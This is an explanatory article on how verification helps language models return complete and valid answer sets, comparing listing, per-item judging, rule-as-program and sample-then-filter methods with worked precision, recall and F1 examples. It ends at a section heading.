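# When verification helps language models produce complete and valid answer sets

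## What makes an answer set complete and valid

Some questions require every correct answer, such as which countries ratified a treaty before a given year, or which drugs regulators approved for a condition in a certain period. A language model's response to such a question may include incorrect answers, which makes it invalid, and may omit correct ones, which makes it incomplete. A common remedy is to have one model propose answers and a program or another model check them.

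In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 small puzzles, such as finding which of fifteen English words contain a double letter. Other puzzles asked about length, a final "s" or the pair "th". The researchers chose these puzzles because a few lines of code can determine the exact answer.

Another example is the set of all integer solutions of x³ + y³ + z³ = 3. Two are easy to find: (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, −5), which gives 64 + 64 − 125 = 3. In 1953 the mathematician Louis Mordell asked whether there were any others, apart from reorderings of these.

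A third example, from business research, is the set of all semiconductor companies that operate in Southeast Asia and whose shares trade at less than twenty times yearly earnings. It comes from *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research tasks for AI agents that search the web.

In each case the acceptable set is the collection of all correct answers. A candidate is a proposed answer whose correctness is still undecided. The generator proposes candidates, and the verifier decides whether each one is correct. The verifier can be a program, a person or a model, and a language model in this role is called a judge. A membership judgment is the verifier's yes-or-no decision on one candidate. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong candidate. For example, a program that cubes three integers and adds the results is a sound verifier for Mordell's equation.

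### A set scored by hand

Suppose the list has twelve words: apple, river, coffee, window, letter, garden, balloon, planet, summer, candle, mirror, stone. Six contain a double letter (apple, coffee, letter, balloon, summer, mirror). A model replies with apple, coffee, letter, summer and window.

Precision measures validity. It is the share of the model's answers that are correct, here 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Recall measures completeness. It is the share of the acceptable set that the model gave, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. "Window" is an over-inclusion, and "balloon" and "mirror" are omissions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Here it is 8/11, or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that does badly on either measure cannot get a high F1.

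| Reply | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's five words | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Window" deleted | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "Window" kept, "balloon" and "mirror" added | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All twelve words | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A verifier with access to just the model's reply can only delete words from it. Even a perfect verifier therefore cannot raise F1 above 0.80 here. In general, perfect filtering of a reply with recall R gives an F1 of 2R/(1 + R), and a higher score requires finding more answers.

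F1 gives partial credit, which can hide how rarely a reply is exactly right. Gupta and colleagues therefore also classify replies as fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, or correct with extraneous answers. A list of the eight planets plus Pluto falls into the last class. In the results they published with the benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had the highest average F1, at 82%, but returned exactly the right set on only 66% of tasks.

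Scoring also requires deciding when two answers are the same. In *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions with three to ten answers each, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) give the example of a model that writes "NE Patriots" where the reference list has "New England Patriots". Their scoring program pairs each item in the reply with at most one reference item, choosing the pairing with the greatest overlap in wording. A judge then decides whether the items in each pair match, and any leftover item in the reply counts as wrong. They score item by item because a judge given the whole list at once tends to pass it when most entries look plausible. Because this judge is given the reference answers, its task is much easier than deciding without them whether a candidate belongs.

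### Where the candidates come from

In the word puzzle, the question supplies all fifteen candidate words, so judging each one correctly produces a set that is both valid and complete. Because the model doesn't have to find candidates itself, any error comes from misjudging a word or failing to write down one that qualifies.

Mordell's equation and the question about semiconductor companies both supply a rule but no candidates, although applying the rule to companies means consulting financial reports instead of doing arithmetic. The model has to recall candidates from memory or find them by searching. On *ListQA*, the best of 34 models scored below 37% F1 when it answered from memory without an extended reasoning phase. Scores rose sharply when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page behind each question. The page contains the candidates, which makes the task more like the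 word puzzle, and the size of the improvement suggests that recalling them was the main difficulty.

A precise rule does not guarantee that anyone can find everything that satisfies it. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. This means no general method can determine whether an empty list of solutions is complete, even though checking any proposed solution takes only arithmetic.

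Some questions have neither a list of candidates nor a sharp rule. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran excluded questions such as "The top 10 vegan restaurants in New York" from their benchmark because the answer depends on whose ranking one consults. Chen and colleagues studied two less obvious cases. In the first, they asked models for every English word with a given meaning and scored the replies against WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms. WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, so a model that offers one of these loses precision for a correct answer. The second case was computer programs that meet a short description made up of prose and a few examples. Any number of programs can meet such a description, and it leaves some behaviour open to interpretation. In both cases precision and recall measure agreement with a stand-in for the acceptable set, so a low score may reflect a fault in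 the stand-in.

A question's wording can determine whether its answers change over time. A restaurant chain's locations change from year to year, but the list of locations it opened between 2000 and 2024 does not. *ListQA* adds dates like these to questions whose answers might otherwise change.

### Claims about answers nobody has written down

Checking that a list of five answers is valid takes five checks, one for each entry. The list is complete only if nothing outside it belongs on it. If the candidates are fifteen words, showing this means checking the remaining ten, but if they are the integers, it means ruling out infinitely many.

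Mordell's question stayed open for more than sixty years. The first computer search began in 1954, on the EDSAC at Cambridge. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, reported a further solution whose two largest numbers have 21 digits each, which showed that the short list of known solutions had been valid but incomplete all that time. Any computer can confirm the new solution in an instant, although the search that found it used a network of 500,000 volunteers' computers.

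The set of known solutions is probably still incomplete. The number theorist Roger Heath-Brown has conjectured that the equation has infinitely many solutions, spaced ever further apart. The density that Booker and Sutherland compute from his conjecture implies that we should expect one more solution each time the search limit grows by a factor of about 13 million.

An exhaustive search can support the weaker claim that the list is complete up to some bound. A search by Booker showed that x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has no solution in which the smallest of the three numbers, ignoring signs, is at most 10¹⁶. He and Sutherland later found a solution beyond that bound, with a smallest number of about 1.26 × 10¹⁶.

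Sometimes a proof can show that an answer set is complete. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that 2ⁿ − 7 is a perfect square only when n is 3, 4, 5, 7 or 15. Each of these values is easy to check (2¹⁵ − 7 is 181²), but checking them could not rule out others. Trygve Nagell proved in 1948 that there are none.

Finite puzzles have the same asymmetry in a milder form. A sudoku grid has finitely many fillings, so in principle a program can try them all. But for sudoku generalised to grids of any size, deciding whether a puzzle with one known solution has another is NP-complete, as *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games and puzzles, reports from work by Yato and Seta. This means that a proposed second solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Mixed Cycle Cover Problem with Required-Edge Constraints* (2026) notes that,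 for the class of puzzles to which generalised sudoku belongs, the question remains NP-complete given any fixed number of known solutions. A single new solution proves a list incomplete, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every complete list. These results describe how effort grows with the size of the grid, and *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) cautions that they do not directly describe the work involved in an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle. Solvers do check that a newspaper sudoku has only one solution.

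Much of researchers' hope for verification comes from the observation that some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. Wei's essay on training AI systems, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of sudoku, testing whether a website works, and web searches that take hours but whose answers take minutes to confirm. In each case, the verifier checks one proposed solution. Another of his examples, "Name a Dutch soccer player", has thousands of correct answers, any of which will do. If the task is instead "Name every Dutch soccer player", each name can be checked in the same way, but those checks don't show whether the list leaves any players out.

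Wei also points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key beforehand, can make checking easier. With a key, checking completeness takes only a quick comparison. For a question of this kind, though, the key is the acceptable set, so whoever wrote it had to find every member first.

### One right answer or all of them

Much of the research on separate verifiers concerns best-of-n, in which a generator produces n candidates and the system submits the one that the verifier ranks highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines success as submitting any one of the correct answers.

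Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probability that the samples include a correct candidate by the probability that the verifier picks it if they do. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, at least one of N samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 89% for p = 0.2 and N = 10.

Now suppose the question has six correct answers, the task is to find them all, and the same 20% probability is spread evenly over the six. Each answer then appears in a given sample with probability 1/30. With the same generator and the same ten samples per pool, the expected recall is 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%.

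Models return some valid answers much more often than others. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four open-weight models logic puzzles with exactly known solutions, and put each puzzle to each model 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent solution made up 58–72% of a model's valid replies. If the models had chosen evenly, the most frequent solution would have made up about 26%. A model whose replies were all valid, with 60% giving one solution and 8% giving each of the other five, would need only one sample to produce a correct answer. It would need about 29 samples on average to produce all six, compared with about 15 for a model that chose evenly.

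The models could produce the solutions they had neglected. When Hou and Tang added facts that left each of these abstract puzzles with only one solution, the three main models gave that solution 95–100% of the time on average, including solutions they rarely gave without the added facts. The added facts also make a puzzle easier, so this result does not show that the models had previously considered those solutions and rejected them. Still, it shows that a solution's absence from a pool of samples is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it, and even weaker evidence that the solution does not exist.

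Verifier errors also do more harm when the task is to find every correct answer. Suppose a pool contains three different correct answers and the verifier accepts a correct candidate 80% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that at least one of the three gets through is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, but the probability that all three do is 0.8³, or 51%. A best-of-n system can still succeed after rejecting a correct candidate if another survives, whereas each such rejection leaves a complete set missing an answer.

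Best-of-n is therefore the easier case, but it is still difficult. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing as researchers drew more samples, while the share solved by common selection methods, such as majority voting, levelled off well below it. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, was tested on a set of mathematics problems, the pool contained a correct answer for 98% of them, but majority voting selected one for about 43%. A better verifier could close a gap like this because the correct answers are already in the pool.

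Producing a complete and valid answer set involves proposing candidates, deciding which of them belong, and knowing when to stop searching. Gupta and colleagues describe the decision to stop as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Language models are better at judging single candidates than at listing whole sets, which is a reason to make judging a separate step. However, reviewing the entries on a list cannot rule out an omission. The next question is which of the three tasks a separate verifier improves.

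## Asking for a list, a label for each candidate, or a rule

When a question includes the candidate answers, as in a word puzzle, a language model can answer it in at least four ways. The same model's F1 can range from under 0.3 to nearly 1 depending on which way it uses.

### One puzzle asked four ways

Take again the words apple, river, coffee, window, letter, garden, balloon, planet, summer, candle, mirror and stone, six of which contain a double letter.

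The obvious request is one-shot listing, such as "List every word that contains a double letter." The model writes only its answers. Its earlier five-word reply, with an F1 of 0.73, was such a list, and nothing in it shows that "balloon" and "mirror" are missing.

The prompt can instead ask for a yes or no for every word. The reply then runs "apple yes, river no, coffee yes" and so on down to "stone", and a few lines of code collect the words marked yes. The model may still get "mirror" wrong, but the reply will then contain "mirror no", which a reader can spot and correct.

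Asking about one word at a time takes twelve separate prompts, such as "Does the word 'apple' contain a double letter?" Code again collects the words for which the model answered yes.

Finally, the prompt can ask for the rule itself, as a short program that accepts a word exactly when it contains a double letter:

```python
def accepts(w):
    return any(a == b for a, b in zip(w, w[1:]))
```

This function compares each letter with the next one and accepts the word if any pair matches. The computer runs it on all twelve words and gets the six correct ones.

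Listing takes one call to the model and a short reply. Labelling every word also takes one call, but the reply grows with the list. Asking about ten thousand words one at a time takes ten thousand calls. Asking for a program takes only one call, however long the list is.

### Listing against judging

In an August 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues compared listing with judging on their 240 word puzzles. Depending on the puzzle, a word had to contain a double letter, have eight or more letters, contain "th" or end in "s", and on average about five of the fifteen words qualified. They either showed the model the whole list and asked which words satisfied the rule (listing) or asked about each word separately (judging). The models answered without written reasoning and used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next piece of text.

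A list's score is the F1 of the set it contains. For judging, F1 measures how well the model's "yes" answers match the qualifying words. It excludes correct "no" answers because about two-thirds of the words do not qualify, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time without finding any that do. F1 also has an easy baseline, since copying out all fifteen words gives a recall of 1 and a precision of about a third, for an average F1 of at most 0.49.

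The main results come from four models in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with lists of whole numbers, using four rules: the number is even, divisible by 3, greater than 50, and prime.

| Qwen2.5 model | Words, listing F1 | Words, judging F1 | Numbers, listing F1 | Numbers, judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
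| 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.660 | 0.936 |
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 1.000 |

Listing scores improve with model size but remain below judging scores. On words, the difference is 0.34 for the smallest model, 0.25 for the 7B model and 0.29 for the two largest, and the 95% confidence intervals for listing and judging never overlap. The listing scores are also low in absolute terms. The 72B model scored 0.483, roughly what it would have scored by copying out the whole list.

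An inability to tell which items qualify cannot fully explain the models' faulty lists. On the number puzzles, the 7B model judged every number correctly, yet its lists of the same numbers scored only 0.70. That inability may still contribute to errors on the spelling puzzles, since language models read text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes spelling hard for them.

The size of the gap depends on the model family. It was 0.04 for Mistral-7B, 0.13 and 0.19 for two of Meta's Llama models, and 0.34 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Judging did better with every model that Chen and colleagues tested, but a user of a particular model cannot assume an advantage of 0.3.

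Difficulty also varies with the rule. The 72B model's lists scored 0.73 for words of eight or more letters and 0.32 for words ending in "s". Chen and colleagues state that judging beats listing for every rule, but they give scores by rule only for listing. The 14B model scored 0.755 for listing long words and 0.761 for judging across all four rules, so judging may have only a small advantage for long words.

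Newer models scored higher at both listing and judging, but a gap remained between the two when the models answered without reasoning. Qwen3-14B, one generation later than Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.497 at listing and 0.795 at judging. Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 and 0.932, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.881 and 0.961. Opus had the smaller gap overall, but on numbers GPT-5.1 did, at 0.04 against 0.14. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for models released since then.

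### What makes listing harder

To list the qualifying words, a model has to decide whether each word qualifies, keep track of decisions it never writes down, copy the right words accurately and stop at the right point. Chen and colleagues ran controls to separate these steps, and other researchers have tested some of them independently.

The most informative control is labelling every word in a single call, because it keeps the single call and the full list but makes the model write down every decision. Chen and colleagues scored the words that received a yes as if they were a list, so that all the ways of asking could be compared on one scale. This makes the judging figures slightly lower than those above, with 0.718 instead of 0.769 for the 72B model.

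| Qwen2.5 model | Free listing | Every word labelled in one call | One call per word | Rule written as a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 | 0.978 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 | 0.999 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 | not run |

Labelling all fifteen words in one call closes only a little of the 7B model's gap between listing the qualifying words and labelling each word in a separate call. Most of the gap comes from having to make fifteen decisions in one reply. For the 72B model, labelling all the words in one call closes nearly the whole gap. A separate call for each word gains only another 0.004 and takes fifteen times as many calls.

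Two years earlier, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, had found much the same pattern with different models and tasks. They gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, six standard classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text expresses positive or negative sentiment. Accuracy was 75.5% when the models classified one text per prompt and 72.3% when they labelled a whole batch in one reply. When the models had to list the index numbers of all the texts with a particular label, using a separate prompt for each label, accuracy was 32 points lower than with batch labelling.

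Part of that fall comes from the scoring. A text counted as correct only if the model selected it under its own label and under no other. With two labels, a model that got each selection right 85% of the time, independently, would have an accuracy of 72%. When Wang and colleagues asked for the selections under all labels in one reply, most of the contradictions disappeared, but accuracy was still 12 points below batch labelling.

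They then made the selection task trivial by replacing each text with its correct label, so the model only had to find the lines reading, say, "Sports" and give their numbers. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B were right nearly every time. The models could classify and select separately, but accuracy dropped when they had to do both in a single reply without showing the classifications.

The more recent *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests listing when there is nothing to decide. Two small models read passages of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) containing one to ten records, each giving a city and its score. They had to list every record once, in order, and then give the total. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B did this perfectly on 297 of 300 passages, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B on 229. Copying items from a long text and stopping in the right place therefore can't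 be the main obstacle for a model like Qwen3-8B on lists this short, although the Gemma result shows that not every small model does this reliably.

Copying did cause trouble for the smallest model in the word puzzles. Chen and colleagues found that 42% of the words in the 3B model's lists did not come from the puzzle, compared with 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model. To remove the copying and stopping problems, they had the models fill in a form that paired every word with "true" or "false". Compared with free listing under the same conditions, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B model and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B model. About one in eight of the 7B model's forms did not follow the required format, which lowered its score.

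These scores are still well below those for judging one word at a time. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap at 14B to constructing the set, which is doubtful because a model that fills in true or false for every word has no set to construct. Code can pick out the words marked true. The form is another version of labelling in one call, so the gap looks more like the effect of making fifteen decisions in one reply. In the labelling control, that effect had disappeared by 72B, but the researchers did not try the form at that size.

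Writing decisions down also helps with related tasks. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) studied models that miscounted the items in a list when asked directly for the number. The failures disappeared when the researchers made the models write out the items first. Counting isn't the same as selecting, but in both cases a model does worse when it must give a result without writing out the many steps it depends on.

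The evidence for other explanations is weaker. Shuffling the words changed F1 by only about 0.02. Rewording the request helped somewhat, but the 14B model scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on four versions of the listing prompt, always below its score for judging.

Extra computation is a more plausible explanation, because judging one word at a time takes fifteen calls and listing takes one. Chen and colleagues therefore had the models list sixteen times, with some randomness, and counted every qualifying word in any of the lists. The 72B model's recall rose from 0.54 with one list to 0.84 with sixteen, still below the roughly 0.98 they report for judging. The comparison favours listing, because it ignores the wrong words that accumulate across sixteen lists.

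They also considered whether instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, teaches models to give answers that are too short. With the same prompt and three worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B had a listing F1 of 0.384 before this training and 0.382 after. On average, the untuned model wrote 8.5 words per puzzle and the tuned model wrote 6.8, when only 4.9 qualified. Both lists were too long, so stopping early cannot be the cause, at least in this model.

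Those averages also indicate that the lists included wrong answers as well as omitting correct ones, so omission may not be the main reason listing fails. An F1 of about 0.38 on lists of this length works out to two or three correct words per puzzle, along with several wrong ones. However, this control is a weak test of the gap, because judging under the shared prompt scored only 0.50 to 0.52, barely more than a judge would score by answering yes to everything.

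### When the membership judgments are themselves poor

On the number puzzles, almost every individual judgment is correct, so any method that makes the model write out those judgments will do well. Questions about law or medicine are harder. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that require selecting all the correct options from a list of three to fifteen. The questions cover subjects such as legal documents, biomedical papers and toxic comments. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right options on 41.8% of the questions.

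Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 90% but a recall of 61%, and on average it chose about one option fewer than it should have. Asking about each option separately didn't help, contrary to what the word puzzles would suggest. When Xu and colleagues did this, the share of questions answered exactly right, averaged over three models, was 30.5%, compared with 33.0% for the ordinary prompt. Precision rose slightly, from 84.6% to 86.3%, but the models accepted fewer options, and the average shortfall grew from 0.25 options to 0.64.

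Two differences from the word puzzles probably account for this. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so they could already have considered each option individually. Whether an option belongs is also often a matter of degree, as when deciding if a threatening comment is also "offensive". A model that sees the whole list can compare the options and apply one threshold to all of them, whereas a model asked about each option separately has to set the threshold again each time. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The questions were also hard for people without specialist knowledge, who got 18% of them exactly right.

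Telling the model how many options were correct helped far more than asking about each one separately. It raised the share of exactly right answers from 33.0% to 54.0%, although precision hardly changed. The model no longer had to decide how many options to select. The number is given on a form with the instruction "choose three," but for most questions nobody knows how many answers are acceptable until they have found them.

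### Writing the rule or reasoning first

In the word puzzles, two methods almost eliminated the problem. In the first, Chen and colleagues asked the model for a Python function that returns "True" exactly when a word satisfies the rule, then ran it on the fifteen words. The 3B model, whose lists scored 0.259, scored 0.999 this way. The 7B model scored 0.978 and the 14B model 0.999, and every program ran. These scores are also well above those for judging, because a program applies the same letter comparison to every word.

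Delegating calculation to a program is an established technique. Here the prompt states the rule in English, so the model only has to translate it into code, which it does well. The computer then runs the code to make all fifteen decisions.

A mistake in the translation, however, affects the whole list. "Contains a double letter" means having two identical letters in a row, but a model could read it as "uses some letter twice". Its program would then also accept "river" and "window", which would lower precision on the twelve-word example from 1 to 0.75. The same misreading would affect every later list too. But it would be easy to find, because there is only one line of code to read, and testing a single word such as "river" would reveal it.

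A prompt doesn't always contain the rule. A teacher might show which essays passed without saying why, and the model would have to infer the standard from those examples before writing code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models could do this for the word puzzles, but they name it as the experiment that would show how far the method extends.

The second method let the model reason before giving its list. With low-effort reasoning on 120 of the word puzzles, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.673 to 0.976 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.881 to 0.964. GPT-5.1's judging score in this setting was 0.984, which could not be distinguished from its listing score. Opus scored 0.999 at judging, 0.035 higher than at listing.

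Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with room to reason applies the rule to each word in turn, then copies out the ones that pass. It would then be doing in its reasoning what the labelling prompt makes it do in the reply. This explanation fits the other evidence, although the experiment measured only the final answers. It also makes the headline gap less important for current models, many of which reason by default. The comparison excluded Google's Gemini 3 models because their interface does not let users switch reasoning off.

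The word puzzles suit reasoning especially well because their rules can be applied mechanically. Reasoning was less dependable when the same two commercial models wrote tests for computer programs, where they had to work out the correct behaviour from a description. But it can help even without a mechanical rule. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that, on questions answered from memory, reasoning improved factual accuracy in every model they tested both with and without it. The gain in accuracy varied between model families, and some models became worse at following the required list format. Reasoning gives a model more chances to recall an answer and check it against the conditions in the question, but it does not supply facts that the model never learned.

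### Synonyms and the limits of a dictionary

In the synonym task, the model has to think of the candidates itself. Chen and colleagues used 240 meanings, each with three to eight words in WordNet. To test judging, they asked the model about each of these words and about related words that should not qualify, such as antonyms and words for a broader category.

| Qwen2.5 model | Listing precision | Listing recall | Listing F1 | Judging F1 |
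|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.153 | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.331 |
| 7B | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.248 | 0.699 |
| 14B | 0.153 | 0.448 | 0.211 | 0.599 |
| 72B | 0.129 | 0.581 | 0.191 | 0.786 |

The 72B model's difference of 0.6 is the largest in any of the word or number comparisons, but it is also the hardest to interpret, partly because WordNet lacks some synonyms. If the words WordNet does include are right, the measured precision is a lower bound on the model's true precision. Measured precision is lower for the 72B model than for the 7B model, which could mean that the larger model is less discriminating or that it knows more synonyms that WordNet lacks.

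One published example shows how much the scoring depends on the dictionary. WordNet gives three words for the meaning "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies": archetype, original and pilot. The 14B model's reply included archetype and original, along with seven words that are not in WordNet's list: copy, master, model, prototype, specimen, standard and template. "Copy" is plainly wrong, but many English speakers would accept "master" or "template" for that definition. Using a language model to compare the reply with the dictionary would not settle whether those words are valid. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark that asks for complete sets, uses a language model as a judge to recognise abbreviations and translations of the answers on its reference list, but such a judge still rejects an answer with no counterpart there.

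Recall is less affected, but a synonym missing from WordNet can raise it, not only lower it as Chen and colleagues say. Suppose a meaning has ten synonyms, WordNet lists five, and a model names four of those five and no others. Its measured recall is 0.8, but its true recall is 0.4. The rise in measured recall from 0.233 to 0.581 is good evidence that larger models know more of the synonyms WordNet lists, but measured recall is not a lower bound on the share of all synonyms that a model found.

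Judging also had an easier mix of candidates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct words and 10% of wrong ones. Its precision is

precision = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)),

where b is the share of candidates that are correct. If half of them are correct, precision is 0.90. If only one in a hundred is correct, precision falls to 0.08, even though the judge is exactly as good as before. Chen and colleagues gave the judge a balanced selection of right and wrong words, while a model listing synonyms has the whole vocabulary to choose from. A judging score of 0.786 on their selection therefore does not mean that the same judge would clean up a long list of doubtful suggestions equally well.

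For these reasons, the researchers treat the synonym results as descriptive and rest their main claim on the word and number puzzles. Unlike those puzzles, the synonym task shows that judging succeeded partly because the researchers had supplied WordNet's own words as candidates. Even the largest model missed more than 40% of those words in its lists.

### Choosing how to ask

If someone already has the candidates and can express the rule in code, it is best to ask the model for that code. For example, given a spreadsheet of companies with their share prices and yearly earnings per share, a program can find every share that trades at less than twenty times earnings. The user should read the program and test it on a few cases with known answers, including some that nearly qualify. Even a correct program can give wrong results if the figures are missing or out of date.

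Some criteria are hard to check with code, such as whether a customer email complains about delivery. If there are forty emails, it makes sense to ask for a label on each one, so that every decision appears in the reply. A strong model can label them all in one call. For a small model, separate calls may be worth the expense, as the 7B model's improvement from 0.471 to 0.646 suggests. Long lists also call for some caution, because Wang and colleagues found that accuracy generally declined as batches grew, up to 100 texts, though in most cases it stayed above 90% of the accuracy for single texts.

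When it is unclear whether borderline cases meet the criterion, comparing the methods on a small hand-labelled sample is worthwhile. SATA-BENCH shows that asking about each option separately can make a model stricter, so that it misses correct answers. Defining more clearly what counts as a complaint may help more than changing the format.

A plain request for a list is reasonable when the list is short, the rule is clear and the model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.976 under those conditions, which leaves little for a separate judging step to improve. This kind of free listing did worst when reasoning was switched off, a setting developers often choose to save time and money.

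Asking a model for a single list is a poor way to generate candidates when the question does not supply them. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model asked to list every relevant element of a document would omit some even with unlimited room to write, because it has no principled way to tell when the list is complete. The paper proposes a controlling program that steps through the task in a fixed order and calls the model repeatedly for small pieces of it. A fixed order protects against skipping parts of a document, but it offers less protection when the candidates are spread across a model's memory or the web. There is no outline to follow in those cases, so repeated sampling becomes the usual way to look for more candidates.

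## Sampling many candidates and filtering them

Repeated sampling finds correct answers that a single list misses, but it also adds wrong ones. Sample-then-filter uses a verifier to filter out the wrong ones. In some published experiments the filtered set is much better than a single list, and in others it is no better.

### From samples to a set

Suppose a model is asked which countries share a land border with Germany. One sample might name France, Poland, Austria and Denmark. Another might name France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and Hungary, and a third Poland, Czechia, the Netherlands and Italy. Pooling these lists and merging the duplicates leaves nine candidates. The verifier then judges separately whether each candidate borders Germany. If it makes no mistakes, it removes Hungary and Italy and keeps seven correct countries. Germany has nine neighbours, so recall is 7/9, or 0.78, although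 no single sample contained more than four correct countries. Luxembourg and Switzerland are still missing because no sample named them.

Simple text processing can merge some of the duplicates. *A²Search* (2025) pools five models' answers to questions that may have several valid answers. Before comparing the answers, it converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and stray spaces. This would merge "France" with "france." but leave "Czechia" and "Czech Republic" as two candidates. If both reach the final set, a scoring program that allows only one match per correct answer counts the second as an over-inclusion.

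Judging candidates for a set also differs from picking a single answer. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a model checks each sampled response many times, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the leading responses disagree and have nearly equal scores, the model compares them in pairs to decide which is right. In a set, two different candidates can both be right, so comparing them doesn't show whether to accept either one. The verifier needs a fixed standard for accepting a candidate, and the system can't just keep the top five because nobody knows how many correct answers there are.

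### When filtering beats a single list

A verifier can only remove candidates from a pool, so the final recall cannot exceed the pool's recall. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) makes the same point about methods that select a single answer.

Let N be the number of correct answers that exist, C the number of them in the pool, and W the number of wrong candidates in the pool. Let t be the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, which is one minus its false rejection rate, and let f be the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. On average it accepts tC correct candidates and fW wrong ones, so

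recall = tC / N

precision = tC / (tC + fW)

F1 = 2tC / (N + tC + fW).

Filtering changes precision by multiplying the ratio of correct to wrong candidates, C/W, by t/f, where t and f are the fractions of correct and wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones makes the ratio nine times as high.

Suppose a question has 20 correct answers. Repeated sampling produces 200 candidates that include 16 of the correct answers, while a one-shot list contains 15 answers, 12 of them correct.

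| Set | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot list | 12 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 |
| Whole pool, unfiltered | 16 | 184 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.145 |
| Verifier accepts 90% of correct, 10% of wrong | 14.4 | 18.4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.545 |
| Verifier accepts 90% of correct, 1% of wrong | 14.4 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.795 |
| Perfect verifier | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.889 |

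A verifier that is right about 90% of the time sounds useful, but here the system makes 200 judgments and ends up with a worse set than the model wrote in one attempt. To find the break-even point, set the F1 of the filtered set equal to that of the list:

28.8 / (34.4 + 184f) = 24/35.

This gives f = 0.041, so filtering pays only if the verifier accepts fewer than about 4% of the wrong candidates.

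False rejections matter much less in this example. A verifier that never accepted a wrong candidate could reject about 35% of the correct ones and still match the one-shot list. False acceptances matter more because the pool contains more than eleven wrong candidates for every correct one, so accepting even a small fraction of them adds many wrong answers.

The same arithmetic shows when to stop sampling. More sampling never lowers the pool's recall, but another batch of candidates raises the final set's F1 only if the fraction of correct answers among the candidates the verifier accepts from it is more than half the current F1. Suppose a further 100 candidates include one new correct answer. With the stricter verifier, F1 rises from 0.795 to 0.803. With the more lenient one, it falls from 0.545 to 0.481, because the batch adds about ten wrong answers along with the correct one.

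Language models used as judges often accept more than 4% of wrong candidates. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) tested the judging step alone, on questions that each have a set of answers. On one group of 371 judgments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.89. When it reasoned before answering, precision rose to 0.90 and recall fell to 0.81. These figures and the reported accuracy imply that about 60% of the candidates were correct, and that the model accepted roughly 26% of the wrong ones without reasoning and 14% with it.

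The precision of 0.90 depends on that favourable mix. With the same error rates on the pool of 200, the reasoning version would have a precision of only about a third and an F1 of about 0.44. Gemini 1.5 is from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

### A model that filters its own synonyms

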